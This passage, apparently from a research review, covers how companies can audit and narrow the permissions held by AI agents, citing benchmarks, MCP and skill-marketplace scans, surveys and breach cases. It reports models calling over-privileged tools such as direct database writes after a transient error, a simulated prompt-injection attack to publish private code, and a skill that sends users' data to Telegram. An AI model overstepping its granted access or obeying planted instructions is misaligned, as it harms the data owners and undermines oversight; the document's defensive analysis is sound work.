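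An AI agent won't complain about losing its access, but its owner will, and the difference in blame applies just as much. The students also had a document that described each team's work well enough to settle every case, which auditors of agents often lack. The experiment is best read as an estimate of what people can do with good records and no social pressure. Two of its four authors work for the company that makes the review software it used, though the feature they tested did not improve the quality of decisions.

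### Removing what a task doesn't need

Reviewers could catch every connection without a purpose and still leave an agent with far more access than it uses at any one moment. Noyan (2026) tried to measure this excess access in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using an invented company with six departments and 600 written tasks. Each task had a label listing the smallest set of permissions it required, drawn from 15 permissions such as reading a database or sending email to outsiders. A language model generated the labels, and an independent expert agreed with them almost completely.

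Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks to predict the required permissions from a task's description, and kept 100 for testing. Each permission counts for one, two or three points according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 permissions has 31 points. Limiting agents to what their department might need removed 27.9% of those points. Adding the model's prediction for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%.

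The second figure is close to the best possible. An average of about 4.9 points remained per task, only about 0.5 of them excess, so even a perfect system could have removed no more than about 86%. But the measure also counts the removal of access that the task required, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In the full arrangement, 23 of the 100 test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed.

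Before running the experiment, Noyan decided that real use would require fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a required permission and average precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed) to reach 0.90. No setting met both conditions. With the cutoffs that Noyan recommends, the model met the precision condition but left 21% of tasks without a required permission, and the department limits added two more.

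The relevant comparison for an audit is between the department limits and the predictions for each task. A quarterly audit can limit an agent to the access its department needs. But most of the surplus in this test was access that some task in the department needs and the current one doesn't, which no periodic review can remove. The size of the gap depends on an artificial starting point, since few companies give every agent every permission. Even when measured from the department limits, though, the predictions removed 78% of the remaining points.

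Noyan's results on dangerous combinations are less encouraging. The system's rules removed one permission whenever an agent held a forbidden pair, such as reading uploaded files and making web requests. With the model switched off, the rules applied to each department's standing access. They cut the risk points of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 57 legitimate tasks. In the data and analytics department, they blocked 28 of 90 legitimate tasks.

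All 28 of those tasks needed web requests, and none needed uploaded files. They failed because every department also had permission to read uploads, so the rule removed their permission to make web requests. Across the three departments, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks would not have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. An auditor who finds such a pair should therefore consider blocking the second permission only after the agent has used the first in the same session. Noyan recommends this too but hasn't tested it.

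No agent ran in any of these tests. Noyan compared lists of permissions, so a "broken" task is one whose list was incomplete. A working agent might have finished the task another way or requested the missing permissions. Every task was legitimate, and Noyan tested the model on the same six departments it had learned from. It is unknown how the model would perform after a reorganisation, or when given a badly worded request or an attacker's text.

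Running agents under real restrictions would answer part of this. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes Boundary-Bench, a method that adds limits to an existing test of coding agents. Researchers use the operating system to restrict network access, file access or administrative rights without telling the agent, then compare its success and costs with those of an unrestricted run. A company could do something similar on a test copy before it narrows an important agent's access.

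### Agents with a stronger tool than they need

After an audit, an agent can still choose among the tools it is permitted to use. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) examined such choices in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, using 544 scenarios from an existing benchmark, ToolPrivBench. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to record that an employee has a new manager. Three standard tools can do this through the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications. Three powerful tools can also do it, for example by writing directly to the employee database.

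The benchmark makes the first call to each standard tool fail with a temporary error, and a second call succeeds. The agent has five turns, enough to retry, so it never needs a powerful tool, but the error gives it a reason to use one.

Eight models went through all the scenarios under five conditions. In the first, they received no help. In the second, the prompt included an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after a failure. In the third, each tool's description ended with a label that gave its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. The fourth combined the instruction and the labels. The fifth was a control in which the labels gave response times instead.

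The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model used a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones, and the share it completed without any powerful tool.

| Model | Too early: no help | Too early: labels | Too early: labels and instruction | Completed safely: no help | Completed safely: labels | Completed safely: labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 12.7% |
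| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 14.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 41.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

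Labels reduced early use of powerful tools on every model that had much room to improve. The response times didn't reduce it, and on DeepSeek they increased it, so the models were reacting to the content of the labels. The two small Qwen models kept most of the benefit even when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers.

But the results in the right-hand half of the table are much less encouraging. With labels alone, several models still used the powerful tool after getting an error from each of the three standard tools. The instruction helped more here, probably because it told the models to retry. For GPT-5.2 and Claude, the instruction without labels gave the highest rates of safe completion, 68.9% and 30.0%.

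Some of the low numbers are also easy to misread. Claude usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the failures. This counts as incomplete on the benchmark, although many owners would prefer it to a direct edit of the personnel database. Llama's early use fell partly because it called tools that didn't exist, and its overall completion rate dropped from 82% to 45%.

This experiment gives the best evidence so far that using a tool doesn't prove an agent needs it. Every call to a powerful tool was unnecessary, yet without help most of the models made such calls in more than 60% of scenarios. An auditor who saw these calls in a log might easily conclude that the agent needs database access. The auditor should check what happened just before each call. If a standard tool had just failed, the agent was probably working around an outage, and the remedy may be to let the agent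 retry the standard tool and to remove the powerful one.

Logs from a period without errors can also be misleading. When the researchers switched the errors off, the two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 8% and 6% of scenarios. After a quarter without outages, an administrative permission could look unused and harmless even though the agent would use it at the next failure.

The justification record could supply the labels, since it lists the permitted operations for each connection. Parkinson and colleagues stress that labels must come from a source that attackers can't edit, and that they supplement enforcement rather than replace it. Their tools were simulated, every scenario ran once per condition, and the labels separated standard from powerful tools perfectly. Real errors are less clear-cut, and real tools don't come in sets of three. The frequencies are therefore weak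 evidence of how often a company's own agents overreach.

Other work suggests that the tendency isn't confined to these models. FORTIS, a three-domain benchmark, tests whether a model picks the least powerful skill sufficient for the task and then stays within that skill's authority. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that FORTIS found substantial over-privilege across ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. FORTIS hides the privilege levels from the model, so it doesn't show whether labels would have helped.

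AgenTRIM, another recent system, limits which tools the model can see at each step so that the model can't choose the wrong one. A company that tried AgenTRIM would have to count the useful calls it blocks as well as the harmful ones.

### Borrowed access at a price

An agent can ignore labels. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes enforcing a budget on extra access instead. Each agent has a small baseline of permanent access and can borrow more, up to a limit that its owner sets. Borrowed access expires after a fixed time and uses up the budget while the agent holds it. The budget refills slowly, and if it runs out, the agent loses all its borrowed access.

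The price per minute is

cost = s × Σ (h × w)

where the sum covers each borrowed permission. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination, which in the paper's example is a broader version of Willison's lethal trifecta (untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send or change things outside). If φ is the share of that combination already present, then

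s = 1 / (1 − φ)

One of the three elements gives s = 1.5, and two give s = 3. The system always refuses the third. Elements still count toward the session after the agent gives up access to them, because the agent still has the information it read.

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a public project. Its baseline lets it read public comments, which are untrusted, so s is already 1.5. Borrowing permission to read the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Adding permission to write introduces a second element and raises the rate to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute. In the paper's simulation, an agent that reads for six minutes, writes for six and returns both permissions uses 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

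The simulation also includes an attack in which planted text instructs the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent's budget lets it borrow access to eight private projects but not a ninth. The attack fails because the system forbids combining access to private code with publishing, so it refuses the attempt to publish. The budget only limits how much private code the agent can read.

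The paper states that this simulation is an illustration, not an empirical result. Its numbers were chosen to show the mechanism, so nobody knows how much excess access the mechanism would remove or how many tasks it would interrupt. The paper suggests comparing agents under four conditions: no help, an instruction, visible costs, and visible costs with an enforced budget. The enforced budget remains untested, but the ToolPrivBench experiment has since covered versions of the other three conditions, and its results suggest that visible costs alone would help less than hoped.

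For a justification audit, the more useful part of the proposal is its use of loan records to suggest changes to an agent's baseline permissions. The software proposes adding a permission if the agent borrowed it in a large enough share of its recent tasks, and removing one if the agent hasn't used it during the review period. The owner decides in both cases. According to the proposal, frequent borrowing shows an operational need but not that permanent access would be safe.

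Such a system would let an auditor remove unused access with less fear of breaking something. The payments agent described earlier could lose its permanent connection to the tax interface in October and borrow it in January, provided the owner's limit allowed it. But the proposal assumes that every credential passes through the service that lends access. A company whose tool servers keep their own long-lived credentials, or whose agents run with an employee's login, would have to change that first, which would probably be most of the work of adopting the system.

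### From a stated purpose to a list of permissions

A fully automated audit would need to read a purpose, such as "Reads invoices from mailbox X to draft payments", and work out which permissions it requires. It could then compare those permissions with the ones the agent has. AuthBench, a benchmark for coding agents, tests a version of the first step by giving a model a task and asking it to write the smallest sufficient set of permissions before work starts. The model can err by granting access the task doesn't need or by withholding access it does need. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, authorisation errors are still widespread among deployed coding agents, even those built on leading models.

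Noyan's experiment measured both errors for its own set of tasks. It compared RoBERTa-large with a simple statistical method based on word counts and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six worked examples. A task can appear in both columns.

| Method | Tasks with at least one unneeded permission | Tasks missing at least one needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 33% | 43% |
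| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |

Reducing the number of tasks that lack a needed permission tends to increase excess access, and vice versa. When Noyan lowered the confidence threshold at which Haiku granted a permission, the share of tasks missing a permission fell only from 11% to 10%, while the average risk of the excess access more than doubled. When Noyan raised the threshold, the excess shrank, but 22% of tasks were missing a permission. Larger models might do better, but Noyan didn't test any.

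In an audit, it seems safer for the software's list to be slightly too short than too long, as long as a person reviews every proposed removal. If the list is too long, the agent keeps access it doesn't need and the audit reports no problem. A list that is too short leads the software to propose removing something useful, but an attentive owner can object. Without review of the removals, about one task in five would have failed under the best arrangement in Noyan's test.

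Three read permissions (for databases, email and an internal wiki) accounted for 58% of RoBERTa's excess permissions. Noyan blames the permissions more than the model, because a single permission to read databases covers both harmless and sensitive tables. Splitting broad permissions into narrower ones would help human auditors for the same reason. The missing permissions were spread almost evenly over twelve kinds, so fixing a few kinds would not help as much.

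Deriving permissions is also harder in an audit than in these experiments. Noyan's model read a description of one task, whereas the single sentence in a justification record must cover everything the agent will do with a connection for three months, including unusual cases. No experiment appears to have tested whether a model can derive permissions from a purpose stated that broadly, and a phrase like "Supports finance" would give it almost no information.

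A task may not have one right set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the tables in which Google and Microsoft list the permissions their services accept for each operation. More than one minimal set would work for 3.2% of tasks on Google's services and about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office products. Each of these sets allows operations that another doesn't.

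Suppose an agent has to find one invoice, and the mail system offers two suitable permissions. One allows reading everything in a single mailbox, and the other allows reading only invoices, but in every mailbox. Neither permission contains the other, so "least privilege" doesn't settle which to grant. The choice depends on whether the company worries more about exposing the rest of that mailbox or other people's invoices.

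Ranking permissions by severity doesn't reliably show which minimal set to choose. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches the addresses of 355 operations and one that reaches those of 11. An automated audit that calculated a single minimum could therefore flag a sensible choice as excessive. It is better for the owner to choose between the minimal sets and for the justification record to include the reason.

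Another approach is to remove a permission and check whether the task still succeeds. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the rule files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Attackers can alter those files to make an agent ask for more access than it needs. A language model first translates the file into a list of permissions. Aletheia then removes one permission, runs the task in a restricted environment and compares the outcome with the unrestricted run. If the work passes its tests both times, the permission was unnecessary for that task.

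This is attractive for an audit because it tests whether the agent needs a connection instead of relying on a guess. It suits software development, where tests exist and a failed run does no harm. Testing the payments agent this way would require a copy of its systems with realistic invoices, which most finance departments don't have. The result also applies only to the tasks in the trial. If the trial left out January's tax forms, the tax interface would look unnecessary.

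Removing one permission at a time, and restoring it before testing the next, can mark two permissions as unnecessary when the agent needs one of them. In the invoice example, an agent with both mail permissions would pass the test with either one removed, because it could use the other. Software that removed every permission marked unnecessary would leave the agent unable to read the invoice. An auditor using this method should rerun the tasks after each removal and leave unneeded permissions off while testing the rest. The agent then keeps one of the two mail permissions, and the owner should choose the order of removal because it determines which one.

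## Measurements and surveys of the access agents hold

No published study appears to measure how much of the access companies give their AI agents is unneeded. The figures people usually quote are about cloud accounts, build scripts and permission prompts, and each uses its own definition of excess access. Studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer because they examine MCP servers and agent skills, but most measure what an agent could do rather than what it needs.

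### The 1% figure for cloud accounts

The best-known figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which reported that identities in the cloud use only 1% of the permissions they hold. An identity is any account used by a person or a program. Microsoft drew on more than 500 risk assessments covering its own cloud, Amazon's and Google's. It counted all unused permissions as excess, so the 1% measures how many permissions identities use, not how many they need.

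Inactive accounts and "super admins", which hold every permission on every resource, help explain why the figure is so low. Over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the past 90 days, and more than half were super admins. The clouds had more than 40,000 permissions between them, so an administrator who held them all and used 400 would still be using only about 1%. An audit should remove abandoned accounts and reduce the permissions of those in use, but a single average doesn't show how much of each a company has to do.

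Accounts that belong to software are the closest thing in the report to AI agents. They used less than 5% of their permissions, and more than 80% of these accounts were inactive.

Microsoft's other editions don't show a trend. In Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. According to its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report*, its customers' 209 million identities used 2% of 51,000 permissions in 2023. The rise from 1% to 2% may not be progress, because the number of permissions had grown by 22% in a year and Microsoft had changed how it described the measure.

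Microsoft was selling a product to close this gap, and a company that agrees to a risk assessment may already suspect a problem. The data also predate the wide use of AI agents. The reports are good evidence that unused access is common in cloud accounts, but a company can't use them to estimate how much an audit of its agents would find.

### Excess measured from code

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, came closer to measuring need. They studied 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small programs on demand. Their software reads each application's code, lists its calls to Amazon's services, works out which permissions those calls require, and subtracts them from the permissions the developer granted.

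Of the applications studied, 47.7% had excess permissions. According to the paper's introduction, the average application held about 419 permissions and needed fewer than two. The average can be that high, even though slightly more than half the applications had no excess, because some developers use wildcards, which are single entries that grant many operations at once. For example, one wildcard grants all 106 operations of Amazon's storage service.

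Shared permissions were the other large source of excess. The paper's over-privilege ratio was about 96 when all the functions in an application shared one policy, and 3.6 when each function had its own. One application in the sample had five functions that shared six permissions on a database, though each function needed only one permission. The function that listed tasks could therefore also delete them. An auditor short of time should probably start with wildcards and shared roles.

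This method works less well for AI agents, because the code can show which tools an agent has but not which calls the model will make.

### GitHub's defaults and broad tokens

Another widely quoted figure is that 99.8% of GitHub workflows have too much access. A workflow is a script that runs automatically when something happens in a software project, for example to test new code. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 projects, identified through activity between 2019 and July 2021. GitHub gave every workflow write access to the project's code by default. Developers could change this with an entry in the workflow's file, but only 900 workflows had one, and the paper counted the other 99.8% as over-privileged.

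The 99.8% figure therefore measures how rarely developers change a default. Koishybayev and colleagues argue that most workflows only need to read code, but the figure includes any that had good reason to write. The sample may over-represent such workflows, because the researchers found projects by searching for events that GitHub's automated user had created. Only 62% of the 900 workflows with their own settings were set to read-only access.

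The data are more than five years old, so they aren't a guide to GitHub today. But they suggest that developers seldom narrow access that already works, which is a good reason for an audit that requires someone to review it.

These workflows also show that short-lived access can be too broad. According to *Granite* (2025), GitHub cancels a workflow's standard token when the job ends. But a developer can set the token's permissions only for a whole workflow or job, so a step that only reads code also gets the write access that another step needs.

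An AI agent can get even broader access to GitHub from its user. In their proposal for budgeted access, Parkinson and colleagues consider a coding agent that uses GitHub's MCP server with an older type of token that covers all of the user's projects. The server version that GitHub released on 25 August 2026 gives this agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. To summarize one project's open issues, the agent needs two tools, both read-only.

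That count describes one product, so it shows what a careless setup allows, not how many people use one. It also shows that the percentage of access an agent needs depends on the unit counted. An agent that needs two of 40 tools needs 5% of them. If the token covers 50 projects and every tool works on all of them, there are 2,000 combinations of tool and project, and the agent needs two of them, or 0.1%. A company that tracks its excess access over time should use the same unit each time.

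### MCP servers that ask for no credentials

Early work on MCP measured what the servers' code can do. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system resources. Many of them presumably need this access, since a weather tool, for example, can't fetch a forecast without the network.

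More recent studies have examined who can use a server. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used search engines that index devices and services on the internet, then sent each candidate a standard MCP greeting to confirm that it was live. They found 7,973 servers:

| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
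|---|---|---|
| No check | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

About 70% of these servers lacked OAuth, compared with 91.8% of the 414 internet-facing servers that *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested. The samples differ, so the higher figure isn't evidence that the problem is getting worse. Searches of the internet also can't find servers that run only inside a company's network, which may be the ones that matter most to an auditor.

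Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 internal business records, including customers' names and addresses. *Exposed by Design* also counted 687 tools among 640 servers that let anyone run system commands without a credential.

These figures show a limit on what an audit can achieve, though they don't measure excess permissions. If a server doesn't require a credential, the auditor has none to revoke. Deleting the connection from an agent's settings helps a little, but any program with the server's address can still call it. To prevent that, the company has to add a credential check at the server or block the route to it.

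OAuth is better but still needs testing. Zhou and colleagues were able to test 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each. No published study appears to have counted the OAuth grants that employees have given to AI tools, or measured how many are still in use. This gap is serious because such grants are among the easiest ways for an agent to gain access to a company's mail and files.

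### Agent skills

Skills, the written job descriptions that agents load, can also include scripts for the agent to run. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in July and August 2026. A language model read every file in each skill and listed what the skill could lead an agent to do. Half could run system commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write them, 31% could send data over a network, and 13% could access credentials.

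Again, this measures capability rather than excess access, since a skill that converts documents has to read and write files. The sample leaves out the most and least popular skills. Three of the five authors work for a company, Metano Labs. The model's instructions are proprietary, so other researchers can't repeat the scan exactly.

Pandey and colleagues also compared what each skill can do with what its author declares. An author may list the tools a skill uses, but the list is a weak safeguard because, in at least one major agent, it removes the permission prompts for those tools and leaves every other tool available. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header declared any tools, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do (88% on ClawHub and 31% on the other marketplace, skillsmp).

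Phone apps and browser extensions tend to do the opposite and request more permissions than they use. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone blocks an app from using permissions it hasn't requested, so developers request extra ones, while nothing stops a skill from using a tool it hasn't listed.

*SkillGuard* (2026) examined 1,260 skills and found that 784 gave instructions about a resource that needs protection. It rated about 53% of the permissions those skills required as "dangerous". A dangerous permission can still be necessary, so this figure is a reason to review the permissions closely but doesn't measure how many are excessive.

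The best measurement of need is in *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which counts an action as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it or the skill can complete the task without it. One skill in the study records a user's working hours and draws a chart. When a user asked for the chart, the skill's instructions also directed the agent to collect network settings and command history and send them to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram.

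Wu and colleagues compared each skill's actions with its stated function to find suspicious ones. They then generated user requests, ran the skill with and without each suspicious action, and checked whether the task still succeeded. Of 68,312 skills, 8,328 had a suspicious action, and 6,590 (9.6%) had one that the task did not need. Pandey and colleagues' scan found at least one elevated capability in 70% of skills, which suggests that counting capabilities would greatly overstate how many skills have unneeded actions.

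The 9.6% is probably an underestimate, though. The method doesn't treat an action as suspect if it fits the skill's stated function, even when a particular task doesn't need it. Software also wrote the requests, which may not cover everything real users ask for. And because the study only examines what skills make agents do, its method wouldn't find a permission that an agent has had for years but none of its skills has ever used.

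### What a 93% approval rate shows

Some agents ask the user for permission before they act, which should keep their access narrow. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these permission prompts. Parkinson and colleagues cite the figure as a sign that users are likely to approve broad access to get their work done. Anthropic published the figure in a post about a mode that lets users skip the prompts, so the company had a reason to present them as a poor safeguard.

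A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 40 of which it doesn't need. A careful user might refuse all 40, plus 30 harmless ones. An inattentive user who refuses 70 at random would approve about 37 of the 40. Both users approve 93% of requests. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests the agent didn't need.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some of the actions went beyond what the agent should have done, and participants explicitly approved most of these. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or automatic review by a model. Justification records may have the same weakness, because they also depend on somebody writing good limits beforehand.

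Salerno and colleagues' own study suggests why a high approval rate is hard to interpret. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115. People said their decisions depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where the agent was running. How closely they checked also varied with trust and time pressure. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

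An auditor should be just as cautious. A log of 50 approvals for an agent's database access proves that the agent asked and the developer approved, but it can't replace a recorded purpose.

### Surveys of managers

Surveys can cover what logs leave out, such as whether a company has a policy or a process for removing access. But they record what managers believe, or are willing to say, about systems they may not know well.

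Delinea, which sells access controls, published one of the most detailed in 2026. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports the main results, though not the number of respondents:

| Statement about the respondent's organisation | Share of IT and security leaders |
|---|---|
| It has a formal policy on the data that AI tools and agents may access | 99.7% |
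| Its policies are documented and enforced well enough to show what data AI tools may access | 57% |
| It checks AI access against policy in real time | About 51% |
| It has no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ends | 42% |
| It can always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data to the person who authorised it (IT respondents only) | 36% |

The first result is so close to 100% that it reveals little about how companies differ. A company could answer "yes" whether it had a one-page memo or a detailed rulebook. The drop to 57% on the second question is more informative because it suggests that many policies don't specify what an agent may read.

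The 42% figure is the most relevant result for a justification audit, but it doesn't show how long the access lasts, because some of these organisations may remove it by hand. According to Help Net Security, some organisations leave credentials active until an audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect the tools. If an audit is the only thing that ends an agent's access, a low catch rate does much more damage than it would if the audit were a backup.

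Delinea also surveyed employees, and 76% said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. This is a reason to doubt the managers' answers, because managers can't report on agents that staff connected without telling anyone.

A second survey had bleaker results. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, published in October 2026, cites a survey of 800 IT leaders in the UK and US. Non-human identities outnumbered employees in 83% of organisations, and only 21% had controls to govern them. A co-founder of JumpCloud, which also sells access controls, wrote the article and calls the survey "our research".

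The 21% and Delinea's 51% are compatible, because non-human identities include ordinary service accounts as well as AI agents, and "controls to govern them" could mean almost anything from a spreadsheet to a gateway. With 800 randomly chosen respondents, the sampling error on the 21% would be about three percentage points, but the vague wording of the question adds much more uncertainty.

The same survey found that 25% of organisations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. The drop is too large to be sampling error if both rounds asked similar people the same question. If the drop is real, more agents are acting without anyone checking first, so the access they hold matters more.

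US federal IT and security leaders report similar gaps. In a May 2026 survey of 275 of them, only 24% reported high or complete visibility into the automated connections through which agents act, although 78% agreed that organisations should manage agents like other parts of a secure network. Kovalsky, an engineer at the security company Netskope, describes the survey, which Netskope sponsored and the research firm Market Connections carried out.

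All three sponsors sell a remedy for the problems they report. This affects which questions they ask and which results they publicise, though it doesn't make the answers false. The respondents have the opposite incentive, since few managers like to admit they've lost track of their agents. Nobody knows which bias is stronger, so the true figures could be better or worse than the published ones.

Salerno and colleagues, who work at universities in Sweden, Australia and the Netherlands, ran their survey without a vendor's sponsorship, and the participants were unpaid volunteers. But the researchers asked developers how they deal with an agent's requests, not whether their employers remove old access, so the survey can't be used to check the vendors' figures. They also recruited partly through their own contacts, and more than half of the respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil.

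One of its findings is relevant to audits. Developers generally understood what they could see and review, such as an agent's output and the changes it made, but were less sure what data it used and what it did in the background. An owner may therefore describe an agent's output quite accurately but have little idea what it read, so the auditor needs the logs to find that out.

### Before and after an audit

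No published study appears to have measured the excess access of AI agents before and after a justification audit. Baumer and colleagues measured excess access before and after access reviews, but their study used students and invented employees.

The closest result for agents comes from Wu and colleagues, who rewrote skills so that otherwise unneeded actions ran only when a task called for them. This cut the number of over-privileged actions in their tests by 88.56%, and every legitimate task they tested still succeeded. That is an encouraging sign that much excess access can be removed without breaking anything. But the figure doesn't estimate what an audit would achieve, because software found and fixed the excess by running each task repeatedly, without asking owners about access or checking for outdated purposes.

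A company with 40 agents could test its audit fairly by auditing 20 of them, chosen at random, in January and leaving the other 20 until April. In March, someone who doesn't know which agents have been audited would judge every connection against the same definition of need. The difference between the two groups would show how much excess access the audit removed, and the number of connections that owners had to restore would show how often it removed access that was needed. Comparing the share of unused permissions before and after an audit wouldn't be enough, because removing the payments agent's tax interface in October would lower that share even though it would be a mistake.

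## Incidents and case reports

The four past failures below suggest what a justification audit might have caught. Each entry covers what the connection was for, whether anyone had recorded that purpose and it was still current, when the next quarterly audit would have fallen, and which of the five tests (recorded purpose, current purpose, need, breadth and owner) would have caught the fault. The published accounts contain little about audits, so answers without a named source are inferences. The answers assume audits in the first week of January, April, July and October.

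### Customer-identification agents at a consumer lender

Guda and colleagues describe the most direct case, a consumer finance project where access reviews covered AI agents and found problems with their access. The agents perform Know Your Customer checks, which verify an applicant's identity. Staff and a rules-based system used to handle about 100 cases a day, and a typical case took two to three days. Now one agent coordinates four sub-agents, which verify identity documents, fetch credit bureau data, work out which payment policy applies and decide whether the applicant needs further checks. About four in five cases finish the same day, and people review the rest.

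The agents' tools needed credentials, but the company's identity system had no procedure for limiting a service account to a particular agent's job. The tools therefore received production accounts with far more permissions than any single task required. Reviewers later looked for the job role that justified each grant, as they would for an employee, and found that some grants had none. The finding didn't depend on any misuse of a tool, because the agent had more access than an identity check required and nobody could show an auditor why.

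The grants would have failed the tests for both recorded purpose and breadth, but the published account doesn't fully distinguish these two faults. A register built around job roles has no suitable entry for an agent, so even a narrowly scoped service account might have had no role to justify it. Guda and colleagues don't report how many grants lacked a role, or how many of those the agents didn't need.

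To fix the problem, the builders added checks to the MCP layer, through which the agents call their tools. In their published design, the layer refuses any call that the agent's role and workflow don't allow. Every call must also carry the applicant's case number. The company already logged tool calls, but auditors couldn't reliably match them to applicants. With the case number, they could reconstruct every call in a case. The builders had to change and retest every existing tool to make this work.

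Guda and colleagues say much less about what happened to the broad service accounts. If the tools kept these accounts behind the checkpoint, any program that bypassed the checkpoint could still use the excess permissions. The paper calls such bypasses the dominant practical failure. The checkpoint's list of allowed capabilities also needs an audit, as do the rules for task-scoped access.

The paper gives builders a practical reason to narrow access. When an outside service limits requests, it also limits how many cases the system can process. If a credit bureau accepts 600 requests an hour and each case needs two, the system can process 300 cases an hour. An agent that makes unnecessary requests, bringing the total to six per case, reduces that to 100. Guda and colleagues derive this limit mathematically and don't report measuring the effect, but it could persuade a team that considers audits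 someone else's job.

A justification audit would probably have missed a second failure at the same company. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents kept applying it because they were still reading the old policy. Internal auditors found the error, which the system's own monitoring had missed. The agents' connection to the policy store would probably have passed all five tests, since they needed it and used it for its intended purpose, but the document they read through it was out of date. An auditor would have had to compare some of the agents' decisions with the current policy to notice the problem.

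All of this comes from people who built the system. They don't name the company or give dates, so readers can't work out when the next quarterly audit would have fallen, and the audit records are confidential. The paper also contradicts itself about the policy failure. In one passage, a human sign-off step caused the problem by delaying the new policy, while in another, the company added that step afterwards as the remedy. The team reports several of its own failures, which makes the account more credible, but it is still one team's recollection.

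### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is a sales and marketing chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft. It connects to a company's customer database to capture and track sales opportunities, according to Forrester's *The Abyss Of The Salesloft-Salesforce Breach May Reach The Challenger Deep*. Many of its customers kept that database in Salesforce and had given Drift OAuth tokens to access it.

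In 2025, attackers stole Drift's tokens from Salesloft. Salesloft said the attackers got into its GitHub account, explored its systems between March and June, and then took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment (Infosecurity Magazine, *Salesloft*). *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the attack, reports that the attackers used the tokens to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce systems from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

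Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. That figure is not a count of confirmed thefts, though it is often repeated as the number of victims.

For a company that used the chat agent every day, an audit in early July would probably have approved the connection, because it had a current purpose, the agent needed it, and somebody in sales would have vouched for it. Checking whether the connection allowed more access than the agent needed is more promising. The attackers queried accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. A sales agent plausibly needs the first two, but it is harder to see why it would need every support case or a list of employees with their phone numbers and last logins.

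An auditor could therefore have asked the owner whether Drift would still work without those records. The answer may have varied by company, because some could have wanted the agent to recognise customers with an open support case. Larsen and colleagues refer to a "Drift connection user" in Salesforce, which suggests that a customer could have restricted what that user could read.

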